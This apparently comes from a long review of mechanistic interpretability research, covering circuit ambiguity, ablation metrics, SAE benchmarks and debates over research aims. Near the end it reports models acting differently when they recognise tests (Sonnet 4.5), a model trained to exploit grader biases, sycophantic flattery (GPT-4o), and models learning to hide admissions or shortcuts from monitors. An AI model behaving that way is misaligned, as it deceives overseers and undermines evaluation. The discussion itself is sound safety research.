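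Suppose a researcher tests a possible circuit by setting every unit outside it to 0. The circuit with only A passes, because the output still equals X when B is 0. The circuit with only B passes for the same reason, and the circuit with both also passes. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both but doesn't distinguish between the other two, because A and B have the same role in the network.

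A different intervention settles the matter. The researcher keeps X at 0 and sets one unit to 1:

| Explanation | Output if A is set to 1 | Output if B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 1 | 1 |

Even a single circuit can have two readings. This invented network computes XOR from two inputs, a and b, that are 0 or 1:

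h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂.

If a positive number means true, h₁ is true when at least one input is 1, and h₂ is true when both are. One person might read the last step as "h₁ and not h₂", and another as "h₁ and h₂ differ". Both readings give the right output for every input, because h₂ is never true when h₁ is false. They give different outputs only if someone forces h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 1. The actual output is then −2, which counts as false, so the first reading is correct.

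### Counting the explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the possible explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried every way of deleting parts of it and found 85 circuits that still gave only correct answers. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", and found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

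They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. A researcher takes the activations that supposedly represent one step of the algorithm from a run on another input, pastes them into the current run, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The team tried two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network's activations perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

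When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading.

These counts exaggerate the practical disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection, and some readings differ only on a combination that never occurs, as in the invented XOR network. Training a network on several tasks at once also reduced the number of explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

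Nobody can search a whole language model this way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) instead took small groups of neurons in language models from three families and tested every subset of each group. More than one subset could be sufficient for the same answer. This was common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

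In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for how many would look active by chance. If a scan covers 10,000 places and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 500 will appear to respond.

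*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which comes from Méloux's group, argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many methods also find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a null hypothesis, for example that the method would do equally well on a randomized network. A researcher applies the method to the real network and to B randomized ones, then calculates

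p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomized networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tries this on BERT with probes that predict whether a film review is positive. The probes did better than random guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomized networks. BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment, because even a random network passes on much of what the words themselves reveal. The test measures only what the trained layers add. The middle layers did add a significant amount of information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb.

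A null hypothesis can expose an explanation that would fit almost any network, but it can't choose between several explanations that all beat the random ones. For that, the paper suggests first listing the questions an explanation should answer, such as "What would the output be if A were 1?" Each explanation then gets an error score:

error = average difference between the explanation's answers and the network's.

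An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest error on the tests. If several tie, researchers should report them all. Adding questions can shrink the set of explanations that get every question right, but can't enlarge it.

### The ablation is part of the question

Circuits also depend on how researchers test them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reexamined a well-known circuit in GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The circuit's faithfulness score is

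100 × (circuit's preference for "Mary" over "John") / (full model's preference).

The team that found the circuit reported a score of 87 percent after replacing the activations outside it with averages from similar prompts. Miller and colleagues varied details of this procedure, such as whether to use an average or an activation from one other prompt, and whether to replace a component's whole output or only single connections. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent and others below zero. A negative score would mean that the circuit made "John" the more likely answer.

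A circuit's score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. For GPT-2, the second method gave substantially higher scores, and scores for individual prompts varied widely around the average.

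Some of the variation arises because different ablations remove different information. Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carries, including information that is the same in every prompt, such as the fact that a name should come next. Replacing it with an activation from a similar prompt leaves that information in place. So a circuit has to include the parts that determine that a name comes next only if the researchers test it with zeros. Miller and colleagues confirmed that the correct circuit depends on the kind of ablation. In a tiny transformer with a known algorithm, they found that one connection belonged to the circuit under one kind but not the other. A score of 87 percent therefore means little unless the researchers also say how they did the ablation.

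### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and method fixed and varied only the tokens. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying a token from earlier in the text. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the right answer is D. The tokens came from four bands, from rarer to more common in the training data, and a mixed sample made a fifth condition. The researchers extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total.

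In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared only about 38 percent of their combined connections, hardly more than the 37 percent for circuits from different bands. The circuits had looked specialized because only 15 percent of all the connections found appeared in all five conditions.

If the connections found only for rare words had a function specific to rare words, adding them to the shared core should mainly improve performance on rare words. But across the models, adding connections found for only one condition helped the other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as it helped that one. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to reach at least 99 percent of the circuits' accuracy. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests correctly detected the difference.

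This is good evidence that different circuits can reflect the same mechanism, at least for simple tasks in small models. But not all circuits are interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92 percent on more common words, while circuits found with common words scored only 72 percent on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words contained more connections.

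*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, varied seven choices that researchers make in their analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. If a company has to file an explanation with a regulator, another defensible analysis could therefore have produced a different filing. Researchers have to test in each case whether two circuits do the same thing, rather than infer it from how much the circuits overlap.

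### Interventions that create their own evidence

An intervention can also succeed by using a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described one version of this in 2023, now known as the subspace patching illusion. In an invented example, an activation has two entries, u and v. Later layers ignore u, which is 1 for sentences about a woman and −1 for sentences about a man. The 
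output is controlled by v, but v is 0 for every ordinary sentence.

A researcher wants to transfer gender from the activation for a sentence about a woman, (u, v) = (1, 0), to the activation for a sentence about a man, (−1, 0). Copying u has no effect on the output, and copying v changes nothing because both values are 0. The researcher could instead copy only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), which changes the output because v is now 1. The model then appears to use gender even though it doesn't.

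*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recounts a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argued that involving directions that later layers ignore doesn't necessarily make an intervention unfaithful. They also pointed out that an explanation based on such an intervention can still be used to predict and control what the model does.

Sutter and colleagues found a broader version of the problem, in which the model may normally use both directions, but for unrelated purposes. They invented a rule that sentences about men take "is" and sentences about women take "are". Pythia 1B doesn't follow this rule, but they found an intervention that made it look as if it did.

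Nobody would seriously propose that rule, but the second example is more plausible. A model could add two-digit numbers by carrying a 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9. If Llama 3.1 8B works this way, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found two dimensions where this worked, but removing them lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this is strong evidence against the carrying explanation but not proof. The researchers could also link the carry signal to changes in the answer other than 10, although a real carry would always change it by 10.

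A theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which a misleading match must exist. One direction has to separate two groups of inputs, and another has to control the output once an activation passes a threshold. The groups must also be compact enough:

gap / spread > (m + t) / (2s).

Here s is the shortest distance from the dividing point to either group, and spread is the width of the wider group, both measured along the first direction. Along the second direction, t is the threshold, m is the largest distance of any ordinary activation from zero, and gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary activation and the threshold. With s = 1, spread = 0.1, t = 1, m = 2 and gap = 0.5, the left side is 5 and the right side is 1.5, so the condition holds. Under the theorem, researchers can stretch and combine directions freely. A version for simple rotations needs stricter assumptions.

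An explanation must pass an interchange test to be faithful, but passing doesn't guarantee that it is. Even the only explanation that passes could be misleading, so identifiability alone wouldn't guarantee faithfulness.

### What a formal guarantee covers

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves upper limits on how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can depart from the original model when someone rewords a sentence. For a sparse autoencoder, the limit is a number δ that no entry of the reconstruction error exceeds for any activation in a given set.

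The set contains every blend of the activations that the chosen rewordings produce at one layer. Current software can't follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new set at each layer. The guarantee doesn't cover rewordings outside the set or errors that build up from one layer to the next.

Special training reduced the proven limit by about 90 percent for one GPT-2 autoencoder, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after rewording. Part of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, whose next token changed in 21 percent of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. The guarantee limits only the size of the error, so two autoencoders with different features could both satisfy it.

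### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that people may not need a unique explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. If two circuits give the same predictions for everything a user plans to do with a model, it doesn't matter which one the user picks.

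The choice of explanation matters to an engineer who wants to switch off the behavior of the network with units A and B. If the engineer believes that only A matters, they will ablate A and find that the output still equals X, because B is a backup. Language models have similar backups. When researchers ablate important attention heads, other heads often increase their contribution.

Another reply is that researchers can state their causal assumptions and test them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify the exact quantity a claim is about, the interventions that would measure it, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For instance, if changing some activations makes a model refuse more often, researchers can claim that effect for the prompts they tested, but not yet that they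 have found the refusal mechanism or that the same change would work on a new kind of attack.

Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. You can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. In the same way, a method can distinguish a feature for sentiment from a feature for topic only if it has data in which sentiment and topic don't always change together.

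Wider interventions can therefore narrow the set of explanations, as they did for A and B. But the researchers already knew which intervention to try in that network, and finding the right one in a large model is an open problem. Researchers also have to decide what to intervene on. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) treats that choice as a hypothesis in itself, because a mechanism that involves only a few sparse-autoencoder features may be spread over many neurons. It also warns that averaging over varied prompts can blend several mechanisms into a description that fits none of them.

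### Many models or many explanations

Rudin's theoretical argument for interpretable models relies on a related ambiguity, the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named it in 2001 after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. These models can work differently, so their explanations should differ and can all be correct. Identifiability, by contrast, concerns competing explanations of a single model.

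When an explanation is itself a model, known as a surrogate, several surrogates may imitate the same black box equally well. Similarly, sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a surrogate of some kind, so it predicts that this ambiguity will be common.

A large set of good models helps Rudin's case, because people can make the decision with whichever one is easiest to read. This benefit doesn't extend to a large set of good surrogates, because the black box still makes the decision and the simplest surrogate may not be the one that describes it correctly.

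## How have interpretability researchers changed their aims and standards?

Even when several explanations pass the same tests, they may not be useful. In 2025 several teams tested the usefulness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by comparing them with simpler methods on practical tasks. The results were mostly disappointing and led some researchers to change what they work on and how they judge it.

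### Spotting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the task of deciding whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B is harmful, which anyone can describe without mentioning interpretability. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets that used different jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply). Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

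The researchers compared a baseline linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with a probe that could use only a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can fit any accidental pattern in its training data, whereas a few features that matched the model's own concepts should capture only the relevant information.

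The opposite happened. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the linear probe reached 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single SAE features couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and handled new prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

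Some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction error. A linear probe that used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation scored 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Testing an SAE only on familiar data can therefore miss relevant information that its reconstruction loses.

The experiment doesn't show why the features failed. The SAE may have missed the right concept, or "harmful intent" may be a mixture of so many concepts that even a perfect SAE would need a long list of features. The experiment also covered only one task, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that SAE probes did worse on average. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked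 hard for a strong baseline.

SAEs did help the Google DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. Correcting this flaw also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without SAEs by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

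Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

### Steering a model toward a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods on two Gemma 2 models. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from published labels of SAE features. One test measured how well a method detected a concept in a text, and the other measured how well it steered the model to include the concept in its answer to an ordinary request.

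A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency).

Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, as happens when a model asked for a recipe talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge.

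| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means (average activation with the concept minus average without) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
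| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Counting words was a much better way to detect concepts than the labeled SAE features were. Using labeled examples to choose the feature closed that gap but didn't improve steering. The linear probe shows even more clearly that a method can detect concepts well but steer poorly, since its detection was nearly the best in the table and its steering was the worst.

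Inaccurate labels may partly explain the SAE features' low scores. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas, so a feature could fail the test because its label is wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this by relabeling features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature with the tag whose posts activated it most consistently, dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

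On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Dropping the filter for influence on the output made little difference. So features that Jørgensen and Hansen had selected only by when they were active also tended to have the expected effect, which supports the new labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but their comparison is less favorable to SAEs than that suggests. AxBench used a large sample of published labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the pairs that their method ranked highest. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on the new topics. Prompting did better on the new topics than on AxBench's labels, so LoRA might have too. Their results show that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but not that it has one for whatever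 concept a user needs. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, and as more interesting to researchers than to companies running a product.

Both comparisons started with known concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains much of the conflict over SAEs, which may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones. Someone who already knows what to look for can collect examples and train a probe, but nobody could have trained one for the question marks before suspecting that they mattered.

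### Settling for partial understanding

In late 2025 the Google DeepMind team set out a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then looks for a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would show progress on the problem. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, linear probes or reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only if those fail. They can still explore out of curiosity, but they aim to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that could confirm what they found.

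The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between an SAE's sparsity and its reconstruction error. Nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what reducing it somewhat would make possible. The team learned more from its attempt to detect harmful requests, because that experiment tested a prediction and showed it was wrong.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives several reasons for doubting that researchers will completely reverse engineer models soon. Reconstruction errors show no sign of disappearing, other parts of a model compensate when researchers ablate one part, and the behavior that matters most now unfolds over long chains of thought and many actions. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him.

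One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that choosing research for its expected benefits steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, so people who think such improvements can reduce the risks from AI should usually prefer them.

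Success on a proxy task also leaves open whether a method will work elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference can help with this by separating three questions. Using refusals as an example, researchers can ask:

- whether some activations predict that a model will refuse
- whether changing those activations makes it refuse more often
- whether a particular change would have made it refuse one request that it actually answered.

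Each question requires stronger evidence than the one before, and answering the first with a probe provides no evidence about the other two. The linear probe's results in AxBench are an example. The two approaches are compatible, since a team can choose a proxy task and also state which of these questions it can answer with that task.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the sparse models with readable circuits, makes the opposite case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares current methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, which gives an incomplete and sometimes misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's state directly and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance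 of noticing when it is about to stop working.

Gao treats the present failures as a reason to raise standards gradually. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests and strengthen them as methods improve. The circuit that researchers described in 2022 for completing a sentence about John and Mary has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao says his team can now explain behavior of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

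Gao himself qualifies this comparison, because the older circuit came from an existing model, while his team trained new models to be easier to read. But he thinks extending the approach to existing models is feasible, and that researchers could use an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, to learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

A commenter on the essay doubted that "full understanding" is possible even in principle, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change the answer. If the goal is only a more reliable answer, the commenter saw little difference from the pragmatic program. Gao doesn't claim the work is certain to succeed, but defends it as a big bet with a big payoff.

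Many people still hope to reverse-engineer models. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on this full time. *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a similar long-term hope at the company Goodfire, that developers will be able to trace a model's problems to their causes and fix them with precise edits.

Guide Labs, which makes Steerling-8B, wants to build interpretability into training from the start. Google DeepMind sees some progress on this but no sign that such techniques will become cheap enough to use in frontier models.

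### Science without users

Another response is that research on a model's internals doesn't need an immediate use. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) notes that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and argues that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He also wants deeper theory, more concrete improvements to models, and less reliance on AI safety to justify the field.

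Afroogh and colleagues would also keep the study of model internals as technical analysis for developers and scientists. For everyone else, they would replace post-hoc explanations with verification, in which qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. A patient would then rely on a diagnostic system because of its tested record rather than an explanation that inspired confidence.

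Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research aimed at scientific understanding from their criticism. But they argue that researchers who say a method helps developers, users or regulators should define what it explains, make a claim that an experiment could refute, and test the method with the people it is for.

To find out how often researchers do this, Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. These are some of the results:

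| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Reports a test of faithfulness | 56% |
| Proposes a new measure of explanation quality | 17% |
| Formally defines what the explanation should achieve | 11% |
| Includes a study with users | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the low figures are uncertain. If Gemini wrongly answered "yes" 12 percent of the time, it would report a formal definition in 12 percent of papers even if none had one. The conferences also focus on machine learning, and user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences. But errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between 77 and 11 percent.

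Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners suggests that a lack of methods is not the problem. Twenty-four had used input attributions and together named 16 methods. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only ten because rigorous research supported it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research lacks the clear measure of progress that let deep learning grow by trial and error, with theory coming later. In deep learning, anyone could see whether predictions were improving. They want explanation researchers to treat measures such as sparsity or faithfulness scores as hypotheses, and to check whether explanations with better scores help people do a particular task. This is close to Google DeepMind's demand for proxy tasks, but it requires testing with people, while DeepMind's pragmatic program often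 needs only a measurable result.

### Shared tests and planted flaws

Researchers have also built common benchmarks, so teams no longer each choose their own tests. SAEBench scores SAEs on practical tasks as well as reconstruction. One of these tasks, removing dangerous knowledge from a model, came from an earlier experiment in which SAEs had done poorly. SAEBench compared more than 200 SAEs and found that better scores on the usual measures didn't reliably lead to better practical results.

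The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests how well methods find circuits and how well they locate a variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. For locating variables, the best method used interchange interventions to learn directions in activation space, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. But an interchange intervention can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so a high score on such a test doesn't prove that an explanation is correct.

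An audit with a planted flaw avoids part of this problem because the organizers know the answer. In 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to find the flaw in a model it had trained to exploit its grader's biases. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Google DeepMind cites this audit to show that a measurable task can test understanding directly.

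The audit is weaker evidence for SAEs in particular, because an ordinary search of the training data by meaning also worked well for finding the clues. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the organizers had created the flaw partly with documents that described it. A flaw that develops by accident may leave no such documents to search.

### Before a company releases a model

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behavior and found that the rate had fallen to zero. Google DeepMind recounts that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent.

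Interpretability researchers therefore gave the company better evidence about a model it was preparing to release. They used a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not outperform it. Nanda (2025) uses the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for simple methods and measurable tasks.

The 8 percent is an imperfect measure of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it believed a situation was real, because subtracting a direction can have side effects. Google DeepMind considers it a core difficulty to tell these apart from the effect of lower awareness. The researchers could adjust the direction but had only a partial idea of what it affected, and they didn't explain how the model recognized tests or chose its actions.

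Potts had written shortly before this that he still couldn't point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. His example was an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on extensive adversarial testing of its behavior, but he would also invest in interpretability for when those tests are no longer enough.

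### When is an unfaithful explanation good enough?

The Sonnet 4.5 case shows that people can use a method without a complete explanation. They can sometimes use an unfaithful explanation too. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents said explanations had helped significantly, and 11 said moderately. Yet 15 respondents said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The researchers warn that satisfied people may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier studies found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

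The question-mark feature shows how an explanation can be useful without being faithful. It led the team to a flaw in the data, which they could confirm by reading the prompts. If the label had been wrong, they would have lost only a few minutes. Smith and colleagues also suggest using a small model's SAEs to inspect data intended for a larger one. The features wouldn't describe the larger model, but they could still reveal accidental patterns in the data.

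Moshkovitz and colleagues mention a different exception, which is that a user who only wants to decide whether to rely on one answer may not need a faithful explanation. For instance, a model might justify a date by naming a document it never used. If the user opens the document and finds the date there, the answer is safe to use, however the model arrived at it.

A faithful explanation can still be useless. "The bank would have approved your loan if you were ten years younger" may accurately describe a model, but the applicant can't act on it. A saliency map for a breast scan may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist has already found, but not help them decide what to do next.

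An unfaithful explanation becomes dangerous when people rely on it instead of checking the model. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model admits in its reasoning that it is about to lie. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, all with such an admission, and the detector catches every one. If only 10 of the next 100 lies come with an admission, the detector misses 90, and a company relying on it may trust the model more than it would have without a detector.

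The danger grows if developers train a model until the detector stops responding. This may remove only the admissions, just as Google's accidental penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often without reducing its use of them. One supporter of Gao's program therefore argues that pragmatic methods will be useful only for a limited time, because using their signals makes models more likely to hide what the methods are meant to detect. Understanding the mechanism better might let developers correct the cause of the behavior instead of only removing the signal.
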